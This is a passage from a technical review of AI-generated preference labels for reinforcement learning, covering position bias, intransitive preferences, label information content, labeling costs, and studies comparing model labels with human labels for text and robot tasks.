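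Scores are also subject to position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the possible scores in a prompt affects which one the model picks. For Luu and colleagues' ratings, the equivalent of the swap test would be to list "good" first in half of the prompts.

### Circular preferences and changing sets

A labeler that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that can't occur when each response gets a single score. No set of rewards can fit all three preferences. If the labeler always gives these answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal, so three firm preferences have the same effect as three ties.

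Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with the 70B version. Picking the winner of each pair at random would put three answers in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) a quarter of the time. Zarei and colleagues found far fewer circles, at most 1.7%, but they counted only sets of three summaries in which the model had named the same winner in both orders for every pair. Only 117 to 365 of 800 sets qualified, depending on the model and layout. The studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many circles come from position bias and close calls.

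Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter most to a program that compares everything with one fixed reference, or anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the resulting ranking depends on the anchor, and argues that choosing the anchor is as important as choosing the judge.

In rankings, the order of two items can also depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases with the 8B model and 7.1% with the 70B model. When the replaced answer came first in the list instead of last, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

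The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a third item doesn't affect the probability of ranking A above B. A test that changes the third item would also need to repeat the identical list and count how often A and B switch order, because rankings can differ by chance. If the program draws its groups at random, as Katkuri and colleagues' does, much of the third item's effect should average out, unless certain images nearly always appear with the same others.

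### Images and robot behavior

Image order matters at least as much as text order. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) had VLMs choose the better image in pairs of generated or edited images and found a gap of 30 to 35 points between the two orders. A labeler that answered "first" on 30% of pairs, as in the example at the start, would have a 30-point accuracy gap between pairs with the better image first and pairs with it second. Larger models were no better. Having the VLM write criteria before judging reduced the gap by only a few points, but criteria guided by human preferences reduced it to about 10 points.

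Results also vary with the material. *AesRM* (2026) reports that an existing reward model, UniRM, reversed its preference on 30% of video pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) shuffled the images in questions whose answers didn't depend on their order. For most open models, the inconsistency between the best and worst arrangements approached 30%.

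The order in which possible answers are listed can also cause bias. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) reversed the list of options shown to seven VLMs, which changed 3.5% to 36% of answers on most datasets and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of difficult exam questions. In a robot prompt, a labeler could therefore favor "1" because of where it appears in the instructions rather than because of the second image. Swapping the images exposes both this bias and bias from image order, but separating them requires reordering the options too. In the same paper, averaging over rotations of the list reduced reversals in every complete test but improved accuracy only for some model families.

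The closest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Müller and Kudenko, who used small VLMs to compare images from Meta-World and a simulated kitchen. One model, Ovis2, chose the second image in at least 80% of its labels. With pairs in random order, the second image should be better only about half the time, so at least 30% of Ovis2's labels must have been wrong. Their potential-based rewards tolerate such errors, but a system that takes its whole reward from the labels lacks this protection.

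Verbosity bias could enter through text, although it has no exact counterpart in a single image. In Wang and colleagues' prompt, the second call receives only the written descriptions, so the model might prefer the more detailed one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar problem when VLMs judge written answers about images. They favor the more informative answer over the correct one. On a balanced set, where the more informative answer was wrong half the time, their accuracy was barely better than guessing. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with descriptions of robot behavior.

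For trajectories, the counterpart of verbosity bias is a preference for longer segments, and there seems to be no published measurement of it either. Most of the systems described so far avoid the problem by comparing single images or segments of equal length. When lengths differ, the bias could be particularly harmful because the Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards in each segment. Suppose the labeler picks the longer of two equally good segments 65% of the time, and it is 10 steps longer. The reward model can fit this by adding 0.062 to the reward for every step. If opening the drawer ends the attempt, the agent can then collect more reward by delaying. A simple test would be to add a few idle steps to one of two equally good segments and see whether the labeler's answer changes.

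## Counting the cost of a label

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and a two-step prompt doubles it again. Whether this makes labeling expensive depends on what you count, and papers use at least four different units:

- Calls determine how long training waits for labels, and providers limit how many a customer can make per minute.
- Tokens determine the bill. Providers charge one price for input, which includes images, and a higher one for output.
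- Labels are the answers that the reward model trains on.
- Information is how much those answers reduce the uncertainty about which behavior is better.

Two model calls produce at most one label with Wang and colleagues' pairwise prompts, but up to a dozen with the ALFRED rating prompts. Luu and colleagues set budgets of 10,000 queries for each Meta-World task and 1,500 for ALFRED, which come to about 20,000 and 3,000 calls at two calls per query.

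### How much one answer can tell

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits, and it carries that much only if all the answers are equally likely and the labeler makes no mistakes.

Early in training, some answers are much more likely than others. Suppose again that 95 out of 100 stored images show a shut drawer and the other five show it open by different amounts. The labeler makes no mistakes and rates 95 images "bad", four "average" and one "good".

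| Label | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits per query) | With 95% shut drawers (bits per query) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference, ties discarded | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Three-level rating | 3 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Ranking of three | 6 | 2.58 | 0.23 |
| Ranking of five | 120 | 6.91 | 0.57 |

The pairwise figure is low because about 90% of random pairs show two shut drawers. If the program kept those ties as evidence that the two images are equally good, the figure would rise to 0.56. For rankings of five, 77% of random groups contain only shut drawers, so their order carries no information. When one drawer in the group is open, only that image's position in the ranking is useful, and it carries 2.3 bits.

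A score from 0 to 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most 6.66 bits. But in Landesberg's experiment with a scale of similar size, GPT-5 used only about 20 values, which lowers the maximum to 4.3 bits. If most scores are 0, each score carries much less information on average.

Mistakes reduce the information further. If a fraction e of preferences come out reversed at random, a clear pair carries

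1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits instead of 1. That is 0.53 bits with 10% errors, 0.28 with 20% and 0.12 with 30%.

Luu and colleagues checked the labels Gemini gave for PLARE, which trains a policy directly on preferences, against the benchmark's reward. About 70% were correct for opening a drawer and 81% for sliding a plate, apparently not counting ties. Gemini labeled 36% of the plate queries as ties, compared with 3% of the drawer queries, but by this formula each plate query still provided more information, at about 0.19 bits compared with 0.12. The 10,000 drawer queries would then have provided about 1,150 bits in total.

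This estimate is probably too low, because it spreads the mistakes evenly over all pairs. An error rate of 30% could also mean that the labeler guesses on 60% of pairs and is always right on the rest. If the program could distinguish the two groups, each query would provide 0.4 bits on average. But a label adds little once the reward model can predict it. An answer to which the model correctly assigns a 99% probability provides only 0.08 bits.

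### Comparisons that come free with ratings

Rating N segments separately on the same scale implies N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, minus the ties. If a labeler rates five segments "bad", three "average" and two "good", 14 of the 45 pairs are ties (ten among the "bad" segments, three among the "average" and one among the "good"). The ten rating queries therefore give 31 comparisons, while ten pairwise queries give at most ten.

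These 31 comparisons are worth less than 31 separate answers. Ten three-level ratings carry at most 15.8 bits however many pairs they imply, and each rating enters nine of the 45 pairs, so one mistake can spoil up to nine comparisons. Similarly, a complete ranking of ten segments determines the order within all 45 pairs but carries only 21.8 bits.

### A budget for the drawer task

Prices for small models have fallen quickly. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the labeler in the listwise experiments, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). A labeling budget based on early July prices would therefore be about ten times too high for GPT-6 Luna in late September.

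Small images are cheap. OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, for GPT-5.6 Luna, bills 1.2 tokens per patch. The frames in Katkuri and colleagues' experiments were 300 pixels square, so each needs 10 × 10 patches, or 120 tokens.

The budget below covers 10,000 queries about such frames at GPT-6 Luna's prices, assuming the same image rule applies to that model. It also assumes 100 tokens of instructions per call, 10 tokens for a short answer, and 100 tokens of written analysis for each image in two-call prompts. The second call receives the analysis as text, without the images.

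| Label | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or rating, one call | 10,000 | 2.2 million | 0.1 million | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Score or rating, two calls | 20,000 | 4.2 million | 1.1 million | $0.97 | $0.97 |
| Pair, one call | 10,000 | 3.4 million | 0.1 million | $0.39 | $0.20 |
| Pair, two calls | 20,000 | 6.4 million | 2.1 million | $1.69 | $0.85 |
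| Pair, two calls, both orders | 40,000 | 12.8 million | 4.2 million | $3.38 | $1.69 |
| Ranking of three, one call | 10,000 | 4.6 million | 0.1 million | $0.51 | $0.17 |
| Ranking of five, one call | 10,000 | 7.0 million | 0.1 million | $0.75 | $0.15 |

Every option costs less than four dollars. The written analysis adds more to the cost than the kind of label does, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and the second call includes the analysis again as input.

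The choice starts to matter with a stronger labeler. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. Both prices are 80 times GPT-6 Luna's, so two-call pairs would cost $135, or $270 in both orders. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 10,000 single-call queries would cost an extra $400.

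Luu and colleagues argue for ratings partly because a comparison needs at least two segments, which they say effectively doubles the input, potentially doubles the output, and makes queries slower. In the table, a two-call pair takes only 52% more input than a two-call rating, because the instructions don't double. Their argument gets stronger as segments get longer, the case that worried them most. With 30 small frames per segment, at 59 tokens per frame, a pair takes 95% more input than a single segment.

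Per image, however, pairs cost slightly less than ratings, since two images share one set of instructions. The better argument for ratings is that each answer provides more information. If 95% of the images show a shut drawer and the labeler makes no mistakes, a bit of information from a single-call pair costs nearly five times as much as a bit from a single-call rating. Keeping the ties or choosing pairs more carefully would remove much of that difference.

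### One ranking per round

Katkuri and colleagues also tested making fewer calls on the drawer task, sending the labeler one group of three images in each of the 182 rounds instead of four groups. The table gives the success rate for each seed and the costs at GPT-6 Luna's prices, using the token counts assumed above.

| Labels per round | Calls per run | Cost per run | Success by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
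| One ranking of three, Plackett-Luce | 182 | $0.01 | 0%, 65%, 15%, 85%, 80% | 49% |
| One ranking of three, rank-breaking | 182 | $0.01 | 0%, 95%, 100%, 0%, 80% | 55% |
| Four rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 728 | $0.04 | 100%, 75%, 80%, 35%, 80% | 74% |
| Four pairs, one call each | 728 | $0.03 | 100%, 90%, 75%, 80%, 100% | 89% |
| Four pairs, two calls each | 1,456 | $0.12 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 80%, 80% | 92% |

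Katkuri and colleagues point out that the single ranking with Plackett-Luce matched or beat two-call pairs on two of the five seeds with an eighth of the calls. On the other three seeds, it was 35 to 100 points behind. The differences in means (49% against 89% and 92%) were not statistically significant (p = 0.093 and 0.116), but with only five seeds, ranging from 0% to 85%, the tests could miss a large real difference.

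The experiment also can't show that rankings use calls more efficiently than pairs do, because it has no run with one pair per round. Pairs might have done just as well with 182 calls. At 728 calls, rankings of three did no better than single-call pairs on this task.

Making fewer calls to the labeler saves a few cents per run and risks a failed run. Choosing the images better seems more useful, since a single varied group per round reached 93% on three seeds without any extra calls.

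Calls take time and cost money. Katkuri and colleagues capped their program at 80 requests per minute, so 1,456 calls take at least 18 minutes. PLARE's 10,000 comparisons, each with two calls and six images, took Luu and colleagues about 10 hours per task, far longer than training the policy.

OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6 Luna's price for background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off for those with an eight-hour window. These discounts suit a fixed dataset, which can be labeled in one batch before training. If labels are requested during training, waiting two hours in each of 182 rounds would add 15 days.

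### Training a reward model or scoring everything

Luu and colleagues trained their Meta-World agents for a million steps and asked for 50 ratings every 5,000 steps. Scoring every step directly would take 100 times as many queries. With single-call scores, the cost would rise from $0.27 to $27 with GPT-6 Luna, and from about $22 to $2,160 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Labeling time could be a bigger obstacle than price. At the pace of PLARE's comparisons, a million queries would take about 42 days. Parallel calls would shorten this, up to the provider's rate limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists limits from 500 requests per minute for new customers to 30,000 for the largest. A million single-call scores would take about 33 hours at the lowest limit and 33 minutes at the highest.

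If each label costs the same, live scoring is cheaper when the agent needs fewer judgments throughout training than the reward model needs labels. That is unlikely if every step of a robot's movement needs its own reward, but plausible if the labeler judges only finished attempts. At 500 steps per attempt, a million steps is 2,000 attempts, so scoring only the final image of each would take a fifth of Luu and colleagues' 10,000 queries.

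Without partial credit, the agent may learn much more slowly. If it needed more than five times as many attempts, live scoring would cost more than the reward model's labels. The extra attempts would also take computing time or wear out a real robot.

Live scoring makes the most sense when attempts are short and have a clear end, as chatbot replies do, or when the same situations recur and the program can reuse stored scores.

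Labeling a fixed dataset saves money when training is repeated, because every run can reuse the labels. Luu and colleagues used the same 10,000 preferences per task for both PLARE and their version of Wang and colleagues' system, with four seeds each, so they paid for one set of labels per task and used it in eight training runs. An agent that relied on live scores would generate new behavior in every run, and scoring that behavior would have to be paid for each time.

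### The price of a human label

In 2023, Saito and colleagues estimated that one GPT-4 evaluation costs about $0.05 and one human evaluation $0.75, 15 times as much. The human figure assumes a wage of $15 an hour and three minutes per evaluation, a time they took from another paper. Both figures are for judging written answers, which takes much longer than comparing two pictures of a drawer.

White and colleagues found that people labeling simulated robots gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. At those speeds, the same wage comes to 1.8 cents per rating and 2.9 cents per comparison, excluding the cost of recruiting people, training them and checking their work. The table below compares these figures with the cost of two-call labels from the drawer budget at autumn 2026 prices.

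| Labeler | One rating | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Person at $15 an hour | 1.8 cents | 2.9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 cents | 0.017 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 cents | 1.4 cents |

A comparison by the small model is more than 150 times cheaper than one by a person, but one by the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs almost half as much as a person's. Asking Astra to judge each pair in both orders raises the cost to 2.7 cents, about the same as a human comparison, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add 4 cents to each call. For quick visual judgments, a strong model's main advantage over people may therefore be that it is available at any hour of training.

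A cheaper labeler can be the better buy even if it makes many more mistakes. Suppose GPT-6 Luna gets 30% of clear pairs wrong at random and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 5% wrong. Luna's labels then carry 0.12 bits each and Astra's 0.71, but a bit from Luna still costs about a thirteenth as much as a bit from Astra. This calculation holds only if Luna's mistakes are random.

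## How the results compare with human labels

Language-model labels cost less than human labels, but the saving matters only if agents trained on them perform equally well. Few studies test this directly. Most compare the model's labels with a benchmark's reward function rather than with human labels.

### People, oracles and rewards

Oracle labels are computed by a script from the benchmark's reward. An agent trained on them goes through the same steps as one trained on a VLM's labels, including training a reward model, so the gap between the two agents shows how much the VLM's mistakes reduce performance. An agent trained on the environment's own reward receives it directly at every step, so a comparison with that agent also includes any performance lost by learning from labels. Only a comparison with human labels shows whether a model can replace a human labeler.

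| Study | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Oracle labels | The VLM's preferences did at least as well on six of seven tasks |
| Luu and colleagues (PLARE) | Oracle labels | 70.0% success with Gemini's preferences, 78.3% with the oracle's |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Environment's reward | About equal to rewards designed by people |
| Luu and colleagues (ratings) | Environment's reward | Better than a success-only reward at picking up and placing objects |
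| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Human labels | About equal on two tasks, better on a third |

Wang and colleagues describe their VLM as replacing the human annotator, and it does in the training loop, but their experiment compares it with a script rather than a person. Checks of label accuracy usually use scripts too. For example, Müller and Kudenko collected 10,000 comparisons for each of seven simulated tasks and checked them against computed labels.

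*PrefCLM* (2024) notes that most work on preference-based reinforcement learning uses scripts as labelers because they make benchmarking easier. A script answers instantly and applies the same standards to every method, but it can only reward what the benchmark's designers thought to include.

### Model and human labels for text

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared human labels with language-model labels on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from existing datasets, and PaLM 2 Large labeled the same pairs. Each set of labels was used to train a reward model, which was then used to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model to write summaries or replies. People compared the resulting summaries and replies with each other and with those from the small model before reinforcement learning.

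| Comparison | Wins on summaries | Wins on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between training on model labels and training on human labels was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people judged each reply separately and rated 88% of replies harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either.

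The model's labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, while the human labels recorded only which answer a person had preferred. The reward model can learn from probabilities which pairs are close, so part of the good result may come from the format rather than better judgment.

Agreement with human labels was a poor guide to the final result. With its best prompt, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs but only 72% of harmlessness pairs. Yet harmlessness was the task where the policy trained on its labels did better than the one trained on human labels. Some of the human labels on harmlessness may have been wrong. The labelers had also chosen the safer of two replies for training, while the evaluators judged whether a single reply was harmful.

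On summaries, the paper compares the model's 78% agreement with human labels to an estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison is biased in the model's favor because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeler was confident.

Combining the model's labels with human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. The paper suggests that other ways of combining them might work better.

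### Scores without a reward model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested using a labeler's scores from 1 to 10 directly as the reward. The small labeler was the same size as the model being trained. On summaries, people preferred the policy trained on these scores to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeler's preferences. When people compared the two policies with each other, they preferred the one trained on scores 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, they preferred the policy trained on scores to the starting model 66% of the time, even though the labeler and the starting model were the same model.

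These figures are slightly above the 73% and 64% for human labels. However, the paper reports no direct comparison between scores and human labels, so the evidence that the two are equal is indirect.

The result also does not show that scores are better labels than preferences, because switching to scores removed the reward model, and the paper attributes the gain to that removal. The small labeler's preferences agreed with the human ones on only 63% of summary pairs, so a reward model trained on them had very noisy training data.

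### Relabeling a small share by hand

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to get most of the benefit of human labels from a small number of them. Their method repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The program sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. It trusts the labels at the top and reverses those at the very bottom.
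3. People label some of the doubtful pairs just above the bottom.
4. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times.

After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model labels the whole dataset. In total, people label roughly 9,700 pairs (6%) in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and roughly 6,500 pairs (7%) in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries.

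Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% to 7% relabeled at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% to 7% relabeled by their method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
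| Human labels as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main comparison is between GPT-4o's labels and corrected human labels. On dialogue, the human labels lead by 6.5 points, but most of that lead comes from the correction. The researchers had trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They did not correct GPT-4o's labels this way before training.

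When neither set of labels is altered, the human labels lead GPT-4o's by 1.8 points in win rate on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 2 points. These results give little reason to think that the original human labels were better than GPT-4o's.

The targeted relabeling beat random relabeling by a clear margin on dialogue, but the experiment collected no new human labels. When the method needed a human label, the program looked it up in a dataset that a reward model had already corrected. Those corrections had removed many contradictions, so the labels were more consistent than real labelers' would be. A language model also judged the results, and it may share some preferences with the reward model that made the corrections.

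Human labels still provided information that GPT-4o's labels alone could not. In a separate test on dialogue that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds with human labels raised the reward model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the corrected human labels, from 75.0% to 87.7%. After five rounds without human labels, accuracy was 75.7%. The test shows that refining a model's labels without human ones can't make them match people's preferences.

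### A robot arm with a human judge

Very few studies directly compare model labels with human labels for agents that act in a physical or simulated world. In the clearest one, *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to open a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel. The arm's initial policy, learned from demonstrations, rarely succeeded at either task. The arm then practiced for 6,000 steps and received a reward only at the end of each attempt.

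In one condition, a person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the others, a VLM scored the video from 1 to 5. The VLMs were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, and RoboReward 8B, a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on 45,000 scored robot videos.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
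| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, which is enough to show that the person's rewards worked better than Gemini's on both tasks. But it is too few to show whether they worked better than RoboReward's. Even on the monkey task, the difference between 15 successes and 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

The person and the models used different scales. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had found that a robot learned faster with reward models trained to give progress scores than with ones trained only to label success. If the same holds for human labels, a person's scores for progress from 1 to 5 might have worked even better, so the experiment may understate the human advantage.

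RoboReward also depends on human judgment. People had scored some of the robot attempts in its training data for progress. The other successful demonstrations came with the top score, and the researchers created failures from them by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. The result suggests that human judgments collected once, on other robots and tasks, can replace some of the labeling on a new task.

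On a benchmark of 2,831 robot videos with scores that people had checked, RoboReward was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 with no special training, and Gemini Robotics-ER by 0.91. The researchers didn't train the arm with GPT-5 mini's scores, so we don't know whether a general model would have come as close to the results from a person's scores.

This experiment covers only scores. No published study seems to train the same control agent once on pairwise preferences from a VLM and once on preferences from people, with everything else equal. *DAPPER* (2025) includes a preliminary test of VLM preferences in place of human answers in robot learning, and warns that VLMs tend to be overconfident when they choose.

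### "Human" feedback with no described humans

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) at first appears to offer such a study. Its system, PrefVLM, which was tested on five Meta-World tasks, labels most pairs automatically and sends uncertain ones to "human" labelers.

The automatic labels don't come from a model that reads a prompt and answers. They come from LIV, which, like CLIP, measures how well an image matches a phrase. The program adds up these similarity scores over 50 steps and prefers the segment with the higher total. It then checks each label against the reward model:

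- If the reward model roughly agrees, the program keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%, the program reverses it.
- Labels in between count as uncertain, and a random selection of them goes to the human labelers.

The human answers train the reward model and adjust LIV to the task. LIV also learns to predict which action led from one image to the next, so that it stays useful as the robot improves. Without this prediction training, success rose at first and then fell, because the human answers covered only the robot's early, clumsy behavior.

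PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels performed as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. LIV's labels alone did not train a successful policy, even after filtering, probably because the filter depends on a reward model trained on the same faulty labels. When LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door when the new task was closing a drawer, PrefVLM needed only 500 human labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000.

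But the paper describes no annotators, and the number of labels makes it doubtful that it used any. The main comparison covers five tasks with five runs each. PrefVLM, a version with random selection and the two PEBBLE settings would together need about 5,000 labels per run, or 125,000 in total. People would need about 240 hours to provide these at the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured, and they would have to answer while the robots trained. The labels more likely came from the benchmark's reward function, as is usual in this field.

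The follow-up paper, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, replaces "human feedback" with "oracle feedback", where the oracle may be a person or a VLM. On eight tasks, its method needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels than PEBBLE. In a smaller test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, it did at least as well with 10,000 queries as Wang and colleagues' method did with 20,000. Both papers are good evidence that a weak, fast labeler can reduce the number of calls to a better one, but neither shows how a VLM's labels compare with a person's.

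### How often people agree

A comparison with human labels also needs to allow for human mistakes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the same screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

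If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 75% between two people then means that each is wrong about 15% of the time, so even a perfect labeler would agree with either of them on only about 85% of pairs. A model that agrees with human labels 78% of the time could therefore be making fewer mistakes than the people.

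The formula assumes that every pair has a right answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that many comparisons of text don't have one, especially when the two samples are similar. When its authors and their hired labelers each picked the best of four samples, they agreed only 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The paper adds that high ratings from the same people who labeled the training data are weak evidence of quality, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks in how they label.

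Human labels can still be used to train good agents. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from crowd workers for 30 control tasks, including simulated walking and driving. They filtered out unreliable labels in two rounds, and agents trained on the remaining labels were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed rewards.

### When people contradict the reward

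In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human preferences for two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. In both datasets, the hand has to turn a pen. The human preferences contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% of the time in the other. Someone choosing at random would contradict it about half the time.

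Yang and colleagues treat these contradictions as noise in the human labels. To support this, they randomly reversed labels on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the share of reversed labels approached 50%. This shows that random labeling errors hurt performance, but it doesn't show that the pen labels contain such errors.

Carelessness alone would be an unlikely explanation for 60%, because random mistakes can push the figure above 50% only by chance. That could happen in a small dataset. With 100 pairs, 60% is two standard errors above 50%, and 55% is only one. With 500 pairs, 60% would be very hard to explain by chance.

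Another possibility is that people saw something the reward leaves out. They watched a video, and may have preferred a smooth movement or a secure grip to a pen a few degrees closer to its target. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Kim and colleagues also found high disagreement between human and scripted labels, and took it as a warning about the scripted ones. The pen labels also come from a 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues, so the two opposite interpretations may be of much the same data.

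The script's use of total reward could also be at fault, since people may judge segments by how good the actions are, as Hejna and colleagues assume. Suppose that in one segment a pen starts close to its target and drifts away, earning rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In another, it starts far off and turns steadily toward the target, earning 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The script picks the first segment because its total is higher, 2.4 to 1.2. A person may well prefer the second because the hand is turning the pen the right way, even if they agree with all six rewards.

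*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether people can learn to judge behavior by a given criterion. Participants learned a simple grid game and then compared pairs of segments. Some had learned to judge by total reward, as a script does, and others by regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. When the reward model also assumed regret, labels from the people trained on regret led to near-optimal behavior more often than labels from an untrained group. Some apparent human error may therefore come from a mismatch between the question people answer and the formula used to interpret their answers. The same mismatch could affect a VLM, which doesn't see the benchmark's reward either.

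Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets, where 100 is about expert level, but these scores don't clearly show that the labels contain useful information. The agents learned from fixed recordings, and such agents can do well even with a wrong reward because their training keeps them close to the recorded behavior. For the pen tasks, the method also included a term that rewards imitation of the recordings. Yang and colleagues chose other datasets for their main experiments partly to avoid this problem.

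Having two people label the same pairs is an easy way to distinguish error from different values. If each contradicts the reward 60% of the time through independent mistakes, they will agree on only 52% of pairs. If they agree on 80%, they are judging by a shared standard that the reward doesn't capture. Comparing a VLM's labels for the same pairs with both the people's labels and the reward would then show which standard the VLM follows.
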